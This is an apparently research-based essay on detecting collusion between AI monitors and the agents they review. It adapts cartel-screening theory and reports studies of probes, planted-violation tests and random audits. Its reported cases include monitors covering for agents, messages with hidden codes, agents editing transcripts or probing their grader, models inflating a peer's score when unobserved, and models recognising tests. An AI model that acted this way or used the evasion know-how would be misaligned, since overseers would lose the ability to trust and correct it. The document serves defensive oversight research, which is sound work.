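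Messages can also carry a hidden meaning. In another test by Rose and colleagues, two of four blackjack players agreed on a code in a private channel. One then counted cards and hid the count in ordinary table talk, and the other used it to size its bets. The researchers ran 20 such games, each with a new code the players invented, and 20 honest ones. AI judges that read only the table talk couldn't tell the colluding games from the honest ones unless they had seen examples of similar codes. Even with examples of collusion from a different task, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding pairs.

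The players could hide the count, but their bets were visible. The researchers confirmed the collusion by checking whether the bets rose and fell with the count, which is in effect an outcome screen. Colluding monitors would be unable to hide their verdicts, and a coded message helps them only if it changes a verdict.

Finally, monitors might alter their transcripts, as some agents in the Hugging Face incident did, so an operator should record messages outside the monitors' own environment, where neither A nor B can edit them. The operator should also block or watch any shared file or service that the monitors could use as a second channel.

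### Detecting collusion from activations

A model's activations might show that it is colluding even when its messages are misleading. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test this. Its main part contains 50 scenarios from fields such as medicine, finance and law. In each, a committee of four AIs chooses between two options. In the colluding version, two members first plan in a private channel to steer the vote towards the worse option without the others noticing.

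The detection method has four steps:

1. Record each member's activations during the discussion.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate colluding members from honest ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. Score each member by how far its activations point in that direction.
4. Combine the members' scores into one score for the committee.

The researchers tried several rules for the last step. The simplest takes the highest individual score. Another, for a committee of four with two suspected colluders, compares the top two scores with the bottom two:

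split score = (highest + second highest) / 2 − (third highest + lowest) / 2

If the members score 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the highest score is 2.1 and the split score is 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. If an unusual topic raises all four scores to about 2, the highest score still looks suspicious, but the split score falls to about zero.

With probes trained only on committees, the best rule for each of four open-weight models reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on the blackjack games that the AI judges had struggled with. An operator might do somewhat worse, because it would have to choose a rule in advance and no single rule was best throughout. The probes carried over only partly to collusion that had arisen without an instruction.

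Rose and colleagues checked that a probe trained to separate two random groups of honest members performed no better than chance. This rules out some accidental differences between members. But all the colluders in the training data, and none of the honest members, had been instructed to collude, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction.

### Separating the instruction from the decision

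In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman tested whether this was happening. They reused the 50 committee scenarios, varied the committee size from three to eight members, and created 2,500 discussions in which members had different instructions. In 1,000 of them, at least one member had a secret instruction to push the committee towards the worse option, called the target. All members ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model.

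The researchers also built a second task closer to a monitor's work. In 1,476 discussions, a review board decided whether to accept a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check or a password in the code. The colluders aimed to get the change approved as it was.

Their first control was for timing. NARCBench scores its main committee task after the vote, when the result is already in the data. A rule that uses no model and flags a committee if anyone voted for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. The AUROC of AI judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they scored the discussion before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman therefore took all their later measurements before the vote and counted every attempt to collude, including failed ones. An operator would need to take the same precaution with A, because a probe applied after the verdict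 might only detect that A had written "approve".

The second control adds members who refuse to collude. In 300 discussions, some members received the same secret instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along with it. They then turned down the invitation in the private channel. A collusion detector should give these refusers low scores. The researchers used the NARCBench method to train a probe on their own data, and its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers was 0.46, about the same as guessing. A rebuilt version of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

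A high score can mean little if the test doesn't include refusers. In a further check, a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary honest members with an AUROC of 0.883, but separated them from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542.

To fix this, the researchers added refusers to the training data as innocent cases, along with members who coordinated in private for an honest purpose and members who openly favoured the target. The new probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the refusers' instructions contained an extra sentence, so the probe could have learned to flag any instruction to collude that lacked that sentence.

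The third control therefore removes the instruction. The researchers deleted it and the private messages from the record, ran the model over the same public messages again, and scored the new activations. Colluders and refusers now differed only in what they had written in public, and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On code review it fell to 0.75, and with two larger models to between 0.77 and 0.80. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the probe had never seen discussions with the instruction missing. But other results also suggest that it mainly detected the instruction:

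- It flagged 59% of the cases in which colluders received the instruction but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target.
- When the researchers ran it during discussions, it usually raised the alarm in the round in which the instruction arrived.

### A probe trained on free choices

For the fourth control, the researchers ran 900 further discussions in which selected members all received the same secret instruction, with a note that going along with it was their own decision. By the broadest definition, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The researchers trained a new probe to separate members who had both agreed in private and voted for the target from those who had refused. This probe couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction, because both groups had received it.

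The AUROCs of the two probes show what each had learned:

| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers with the same instruction | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 in the second row suggests that the activations contain a weak trace of the decision to collude, though this trace may partly reflect what the members had written.

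The probe was much less useful at a 1% false-alarm rate, where it caught 19% of attempts. Adding more kinds of innocent behaviour to its training, including private coordination for an honest purpose, raised this to 45%. Adding more examples of members who joined didn't help. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest members who coordinated in private, so it had partly learned to detect private agreement of any kind. This would be a problem if A and B had good reasons to divide their work.

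### How much the public discussion reveals

Probes look especially good next to detectors that read only messages, but that comparison can be unfair if the messages contain no evidence. The fifth control measures how much evidence they contain. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message argued for. On a sample of 60 messages, its labels matched the majority label of three people 97% of the time.

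In 57% of attempts to collude, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. On code review the figure was 52%. The researchers trained a classifier on every member's public position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 5% of attempts on the committee task and 36% on code review. The probe trained with refusers therefore got much of its lead from the secret instruction, which a reader of the public discussion couldn't see.

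Most of the silent attempts failed, and only 19% of the successful attempts were silent. Committee members usually have to persuade others to win a vote. Two monitors whose approvals are enough to put a change live don't have to persuade anyone else, so successful collusion between them might be silent much more often.

### Goals trained into the weights

A monitor might also collude because of its training, in which case there would be no instruction to find. For their last control, Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on replies from members who had coordinated honestly. They then put both copies and the original model into new committees with identical, honest instructions. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, while the other copy and the original never did.

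The probe trained with refusers reached an AUROC of 0.995 in separating members with the trained-in goal from members that ran on the honest copy, and the probe trained on free choices reached 0.928. Both still worked on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, so they weren't just detecting open support for it.

The results were worse when the researchers used thresholds from the earlier tests to decide which committees to flag. The probe trained with refusers flagged every committee with a trained-in goal, but also 21% of those with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the committees with a trained-in goal.

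The probes also may not have detected a goal. They may have picked up traces of the colluders' writing style left by training on their replies, since the honest copy learned from different replies. The test covered only ten scenarios.

### Which results apply to monitors

Of these experiments, the review boards most resemble the setup with A and B, because their members approved or rejected flawed code. The main results held there too. But the researchers had told or trained the colluders to collude, and the boards discussed each change as a group. The internals of a monitor that reviews changes alone and covers for an agent without being told or trained to may be quite different.

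The evidence on uninstructed collusion is limited and mixed. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe, without retraining, to published episodes in which agents that reviewed each other's work had colluded openly. The probe's AUROC was 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89. But in the 229 episodes that Rose and colleagues examined, a search of the messages would have found almost nothing. An operator should search the messages first, because doing so takes little effort and is sometimes enough, but shouldn't treat an empty search as proof of honesty.

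A probe that detects instructions is still useful for finding those the operator cannot see, such as one that an agent has hidden in the code under review or that someone has slipped into A's settings. The free-choice method is a better model of a monitor that decides by itself to collude. The rest of this design is untested and its figures are invented. The operator would invite A in neutral words to cover for its partner, and would leave the decision to A. It would repeat this with many planted violations, train a probe on the difference between the reviews in which A agreed and those in which it refused, and use the probe to score A before each verdict.

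Even a weak probe could help. Suppose A knowingly approves 6 violations among its 880 weekly approvals, and a probe catches 45% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. It would flag about 3 of the 6 and about 9 innocent approvals. The staff could check all 12 and still have time for 8 other changes. If they spent all 20 checks on random approvals instead, they would find one such violation about every seven weeks.

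This depends on the false-alarm rate staying at 1%. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee and code-review tasks without adjusting its threshold, the rate rose to between 2.5% and 4%. At 4%, the staff would get about 35 false flags a week. At 25%, which is close to the rates in the test of trained-in goals, they would get more than 200. The operator should reset the threshold using changes it knows are harmless, which requires no examples of collusion.

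An operator that rents its monitors through another company's interface usually can't use such a probe because it has no access to the activations. It would have to rely on messages and verdicts, or ask the provider to run the probe.

The definition of collusion suggests a simpler target for a probe, whether A recognised the violation. To train it, the operator would show A both violations and harmless changes in new conversations, without naming an author, and keep only the cases A judges correctly. If A later approved a change and the probe indicated that A had recognised a violation in it, the operator would have reason to investigate, whatever A's motive.

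No published study appears to have tried this on colluding monitors. The probe would need controls like those above, because it might respond to a word in the code, such as "disable", instead of to A's recognition of a violation. The operator should test the probe on harmless changes that contain the same words, and on violations that A fails to identify even when asked directly. If the probe also gives those missed violations high scores, it is detecting something about the code and can't show that A knew what it was approving.

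## Colluders who know the test

A cartel that learns how an authority looks for it can change its behaviour. An AI monitor may have learned about collusion tests from published research before it reviews any code. Leniency works better when colluders know about it, because firms can't race to accept an offer they haven't heard of. The other tools all depend to some degree on colluders not knowing how they work.

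### How cartels get past a screen

Harrington points out that a cartel could easily pass the two tests that Bajari and Ye applied to highway contracts. Those tests are meant to detect bids that move together without a reason, and firms that respond differently to the same costs. A cartel passes both if every member multiplies its competitive bid by the same factor. If three firms would bid 100, 104 and 110 under competition and each adds 20%, they bid 120, 124.8 and 132. The same firm wins and the bids still respond to costs in the same way, but the buyer pays 20 more.

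In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) told firms about a test and observed their response. They studied construction firms that bid for contracts from a Japanese ministry, which scores each bid by dividing its quality by its price. When the scores of competing firms almost tie, the winner is nearly random, so narrow winners and narrow losers should bid similar prices on average. The researchers found 242 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They wrote to a random subset of these firms, explaining the test and telling them they had failed it.

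After the letters, the test no longer detected collusion among the firms that had received one, while it still did among the others. But neither the bids nor the quality of proposals changed significantly, as they probably would have if the firms had started to compete. Fewer firms submitted valid bids, or more of them bid above the buyer's maximum price and so could not win. Firms that narrowly won also tended to have less work in hand than firms that narrowly lost, as would happen in a cartel that shares out contracts. The researchers concluded that the firms were hiding the evidence and still colluding. In a later version, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) described the first result more cautiously, writing that the test had become "less able" to reject competition.

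They advise regulators to be careful about sharing such details with firms. Disclosure sometimes works, though. Nasdaq dealers changed their quotes as soon as newspapers reported that they might be colluding. Kawai and Nakabayashi think the publicity put unusual pressure on the dealers, whereas the Japanese firms received a private letter.

### A screen that strengthens a cartel

A badly chosen test can even help a cartel. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a test for one kind of structural break, a sudden jump in the winning bid.

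In an example with invented numbers, two firms with no costs bid for a series of contracts, and the buyer pays at most 100. Both firms are impatient, with a discount factor of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 that a two-firm cartel needs. Without an authority, they would undercut each other until the price reached zero. The authority then announces that it will examine the first three auctions and fine each firm 1,000 if the winning bid jumps by more than 10.

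The firms respond by bidding 100, 100 and 90, with the winner decided by chance, and by threatening to bid zero after any cheating. A loyal firm expects to earn 50 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.16 × 45, or about 77 in today's terms. A firm that undercuts in the first auction earns almost 100, but the price then falls to zero and the authority fines both firms. The fine costs the cheat 0.16 × 1,000 = 160 in today's terms, which is more than it gained, so the fine provides the punishment that the cartel lacked. The firms bid 90 in the third auction because even the smallest undercut then counts as a jump of more than 10.

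### Safe tests

The jump test backfires because a firm that leaves the cartel and competes will fail it. Ortner and colleagues therefore recommend safe tests, which competing firms pass. A firm competes, in their definition, if each of its bids earns the most it can expect in that auction, given what it knows and how its rivals bid. A test is safe if, in every market the authority considers possible:

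probability that a competing firm passes ≥ 1 − G(M)

M is the number of auctions in the data, and G(M) is a false-alarm rate that shrinks towards zero as M grows. The firm must pass even if its rivals collude, and no matter what it knows, including its rivals' costs. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) developed tests that allow for such differences in information.

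One safe test counts how often a firm narrowly loses. Suppose preparing a bid costs at least 3% of the buyer's maximum price. A competing firm must expect to recover this cost, so it earns a margin of at least 3% when it wins. If it lost by less than 1% in more than a third of auctions, it could cut its bids by 1% and win enough extra contracts to raise its profit. A competing firm would already have done this, so frequent narrow losses suggest the firm isn't trying to win.

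The argument that such tests can't help a cartel has five steps:

1. Any cartel member can start to compete when the authority begins to collect data, whatever the other members do.
2. Because the test is safe, a member that does so will almost certainly pass.
3. The cartel therefore can't use the authority's fine to threaten a member that wants to leave.
4. Its harshest punishment is then almost the same as it was without the test, so it can't sustain higher prices than before.
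5. Firms that compete lose almost nothing either, so the test doesn't push them towards a cartel.

A safe test may still miss the cartel. Ortner and colleagues show that a cartel that survives will adapt until it passes the test, so the test should almost never raise an alarm. A lack of alarms is therefore poor evidence that a market is competitive.

The test can still help if passing it lowers the cartel's profits. Suppose two firms each pay 3 to prepare a bid and have no other costs, and a buyer pays at most 100 and cancels any auction with a single bidder. The firms do best if both always bid 100, which earns each an average of 50 − 3 = 47 per auction. Undercutting earns 97 once and nothing afterwards. By the condition for a stable cartel given earlier, the discount factor must be at least (97 − 47) / (97 − 0), or about 0.52. But identical bids fail the test for narrow losses. To pass,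 the winner must often bid clearly below 100, which makes staying in the cartel less profitable. Firms that were only just patient enough to collude will then stop colluding, though more patient firms may continue.

By this standard, the Japanese letters had little effect because the firms could apparently pass without giving up much profit. A test that forced them to lower their prices might have had more effect.

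### Signs of adaptation in Tsuchiura

Ortner and colleagues also looked for adaptation in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. Authorities often screen for bids that are unusually close together. In Tsuchiura, close bids were unusually rare, and few winning bids were near the buyer's maximum price. A cartel trying to avoid such screens might produce this pattern.

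The gap is itself suspicious. If a firm bids 100 and no rival ever bids between 100 and 102, the firm could bid 101 and win just as often. A competing firm would raise its bid and so pass a test for missing bids, which makes that test safe too. A cartel that changes its bids to pass one safe test can therefore fail another. But the gap is only suggestive evidence that cartels adapt, because it could also appear if an intermediary was coordinating the bids.

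An authority can also combine several safe tests by flagging any firm that fails at least one, and the combined test is still safe. Or it can start with an easy-to-run but unsafe screen, such as one for high prices, and investigate only the flagged firms that also fail a safe test.

### Which premises hold for monitors

The rest of this section applies safe tests to AI monitors by analogy, using invented figures for A and B.

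The theory assumes the investigator knows what honest behaviour looks like. A competing firm maximises its profit, but an honest monitor has limited skill and makes mistakes. Chassang and Ortner note that a firm can also fail a test because of mistakes or wrong beliefs about its rivals. If every honest monitor is to pass a test, weak ones must pass too, so monitor A could pass by pretending to be weak, as in the decision audit.

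The operator can partly avoid this by using only violations that any usable monitor would catch. A two-name probe built from such violations is nearly a safe test, because an honest monitor flags a line that plainly disables the security log, regardless of whose name is on it or what B decides. The screen for joint misses isn't safe, because two honest monitors with the same blind spots can fail it.

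The argument also holds only if a member that wants to stop colluding has a way to do so. An operator could accidentally block this by replacing any monitor whose miss rate changes abruptly, because a monitor that stops covering for its partner will set off the alarm, much like the price war in the example. If A cares about being replaced, it then has a reason to keep colluding. The operator can avoid this problem by rechecking past approvals after a sudden improvement, and by judging A on its latest verdicts.

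A cartel also breaks up when collusion stops being profitable. But if A covers for the agent because they share a goal, making collusion unprofitable won't stop it. A test that A has to pass can still limit how many violations A lets through, which helps the operator even if A remains just as willing to collude.

The most serious difference is that antitrust tests examine a firm's bids for real contracts, while the monitor test uses planted violations that aren't part of the agent's real work. A firm therefore can't pass by behaving well only in a test. But if monitor A can tell which violations are planted, it can report those and still cover up the real ones.

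### Monitors that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that an operator couldn't rule out evaluation awareness by reading what the model writes. In its experiments, researchers changed the internal activity of a small reasoning model while two copies of it set prices. Depending on the change, the copies' profits ranged from almost fully competitive to 78% of the possible gain from collusion. Across that range, an AI judge that read the model's reasoning rated it 32% to 34% likely to be collusive. Ratings from a panel of seven judges did not track the change either.

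If behaviour can change this much without a visible trace in the reasoning, a model might also recognise a test and adjust without mentioning it. The position paper raises this concern but doesn't measure how often it happens.

Other evidence shows that models act on their beliefs about who is watching or grading them. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments inflated a peer's score only when they believed they were unobserved, and many agents in the Hugging Face incident tried hard to find out how their grader worked. Neither case shows how often a monitor would recognise a planted violation in ordinary code.

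An operator could estimate this for its own monitor by comparing planted violations with real ones. If staff check 20 randomly chosen changes a week before seeing A's verdicts, they will find about 40 real violations in a year. Suppose A flagged 95% of the planted violations but only 70% of those 40. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the real violations may have been harder to spot. To reduce this problem, the operator can model the planted violations on real ones that staff found earlier.

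The position paper also recommends keeping test material off the public internet, replacing it often and testing each model with many different partners. An operator with access to a model's activations could check them for signs that the model believes it is being tested, then adjust them to push the model towards believing that it isn't.

### Where an AI colluder is stronger or weaker than a cartel

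Besides evaluation awareness, an AI colluder may have the advantage of already knowing the published tests from its training data, whereas the Japanese firms learned about the test from a letter. All copies of the model then have knowledge of the published tests. Copies can also pass on new discoveries if they share a log or message board, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Idowu and colleagues list agents that learn to evade detection among the open problems for anti-collusion methods.

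But the operator has powers over A that no authority has over a firm. It can test a frozen copy of A as often as it likes, then erase every trace of the test. A cartel that receives a suspicious inquiry can warn its members and prepare for the next one, but a copy of A that recognises a test can't warn the others if the operator has closed every channel between them. The next copy also starts with no memory of the test.

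The operator can also randomise without A learning the result. Even if A knows that a third of the violations it sees are planted, it has to treat them all alike unless it can tell which ones. Disclosing the test then doesn't make it easy for a colluder to pass, because A can pass only by catching real violations too. The operator can therefore reveal that it runs tests, as long as it hides which items are tests.

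### What happens when agents know about oversight

Two sets of experiments with pricing agents show how AI systems respond to oversight they know about. In the position paper's experiments, two copies of a small model played a 300-round pricing game 20 times in each condition. A profit gain of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means monopoly profits.

| What the agents were told | Average profit gain | 95% confidence interval |
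|---|---|---|
| Nothing about monitoring | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
| Someone will monitor their behaviour | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Someone will monitor their reasoning | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.67 |
| Someone will monitor both | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.43 |

The average gain fell by more than a third when the agents expected someone to monitor their behaviour, a reduction the paper calls marginal. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Profits also stayed above the competitive level in every condition. When the researchers added an AI "warden" that could fine the agents, the average gain was 0.39, hardly lower than without oversight.

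These results come from one small model, and other models may respond differently. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML 2026) compared three models under three kinds of oversight. The overseer either only logged the agent's prices, asked it once to revise a price, or vetoed prices outright.

No method worked best for all three models. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past that level, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under every method. The models also seemed to interpret the rule differently. DeepSeek treated the price limit as a target to overshoot, and GPT-5.4 mini stayed just under it.

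A monitor could likewise keep its ratings just under a known threshold, as in the decision audit. An operator also can't assume that a method that works on A will work on B, or on the next version of A.

Anto and Vazquez also examined the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a field where the agents had to disclose their strategy. The disclosure field was the clearest, but none of the three reliably showed how an agent understood the rule. Some agents left strategic reasoning out of their public justifications but kept it in their notes. In other cases, even the notes didn't make the strategy clear.

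### A ceiling on detection

Colluders who keep adapting can also make their behaviour look more and more like that of honest agents. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses a standard result from statistics to show how this limits any test that relies only on observed messages, actions and timing:

share of colluders caught ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

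Here ε measures how far the colluders' observable behaviour differs from honest behaviour, and is 0 if the two are identical. If ε is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no test can catch more than 1% + 5% = 6% of colluders. The limit is even lower for an investigator who sees only part of the record.

The more information colluders exchange, the harder it is for them to stay hidden by keeping ε small. Ghanem proposes an experiment in which colluding agents change their hidden signals after each round to escape a detector. The results in his tables are placeholders, so they provide no evidence about how well the detector would work.

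The ceiling matters less to an operator than to an outsider. Ghanem assumes an investigator who only watches and can't see inside the agents. An operator can intervene, for example by changing the partner's name, and this may expose a difference that didn't show up in normal work.

The ceiling also rises as A makes more independent decisions, because their values of ε add up. After 100 decisions with an ε of 0.005 each, the total is 0.5, and the ceiling is 1% + 50% = 51%. Colluders who act often therefore become easier to detect, but a monitor that covers for its partner only once may leave too little evidence for any test.

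### Random audits and rare disasters

Random, unannounced checks of real work avoid evaluation awareness. If the operator draws the sample after A has given its verdicts, A has no test to recognise. In the Gujarat experiment, engineers similarly repeated a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings without warning.

Suppose the staff read 20 of the 880 changes that A approves each week, so each has a 2.3% chance of a check. If A has let through n violations, the chance that staff have found at least one is:

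1 − (1 − 20/880)ⁿ

If A lets through 6 violations a week, this chance is about 13% after one week, 75% after ten weeks and 90% after 17. When staff find a violation, they know that A let it through but not whether A colluded. The operator can then run the other tests on A. Knowing about the audits in advance doesn't help A, as long as it can't predict or influence the draw.

This works well when harm accumulates slowly, as it usually does with a cartel. If a petrol station sells 1,000 litres a day at 20 cents above the competitive price, its customers lose €200 a day, or €73,000 a year. If an authority ends the cartel after one year instead of two, customers lose half as much, and a court can order the station to compensate them.

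A monitor can do most of its harm with a single approval. If the agent's change exposes all customer records to an intruder, finding it 17 weeks later is too late. The staff's random sample has a 2.3% chance of including that change. To raise the chance to 90%, they would have to read 792 approved changes a week instead of 20, and to prevent the harm they would have to read them before the changes went live.

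A perfect test record doesn't remove the risk either. If A catches all of 3,000 planted violations, the operator can be 95% confident only that A's miss rate on such violations is below about 0.1%. With roughly 2,080 real violations a year, A could still miss about two of them. Collecting this record would also take almost three years at 20 planted violations a week. The result means little if A can recognise the tests.

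The operator should therefore divide its checks according to how much damage a change could do. Suppose 15 of the approved changes each week affect systems where one mistake could be disastrous. The staff can read all 15 before they go live and spend the other 5 checks on a random sample of the rest. A fixed rule, such as one based on which files a change touches, has to select the 15, because A could otherwise classify a dangerous change as harmless. This slows the search for ordinary collusion. With only 5 random checks a week, the staff would need about 66 weeks instead of 17 for a 90% chance of finding one of the violations that A lets through.
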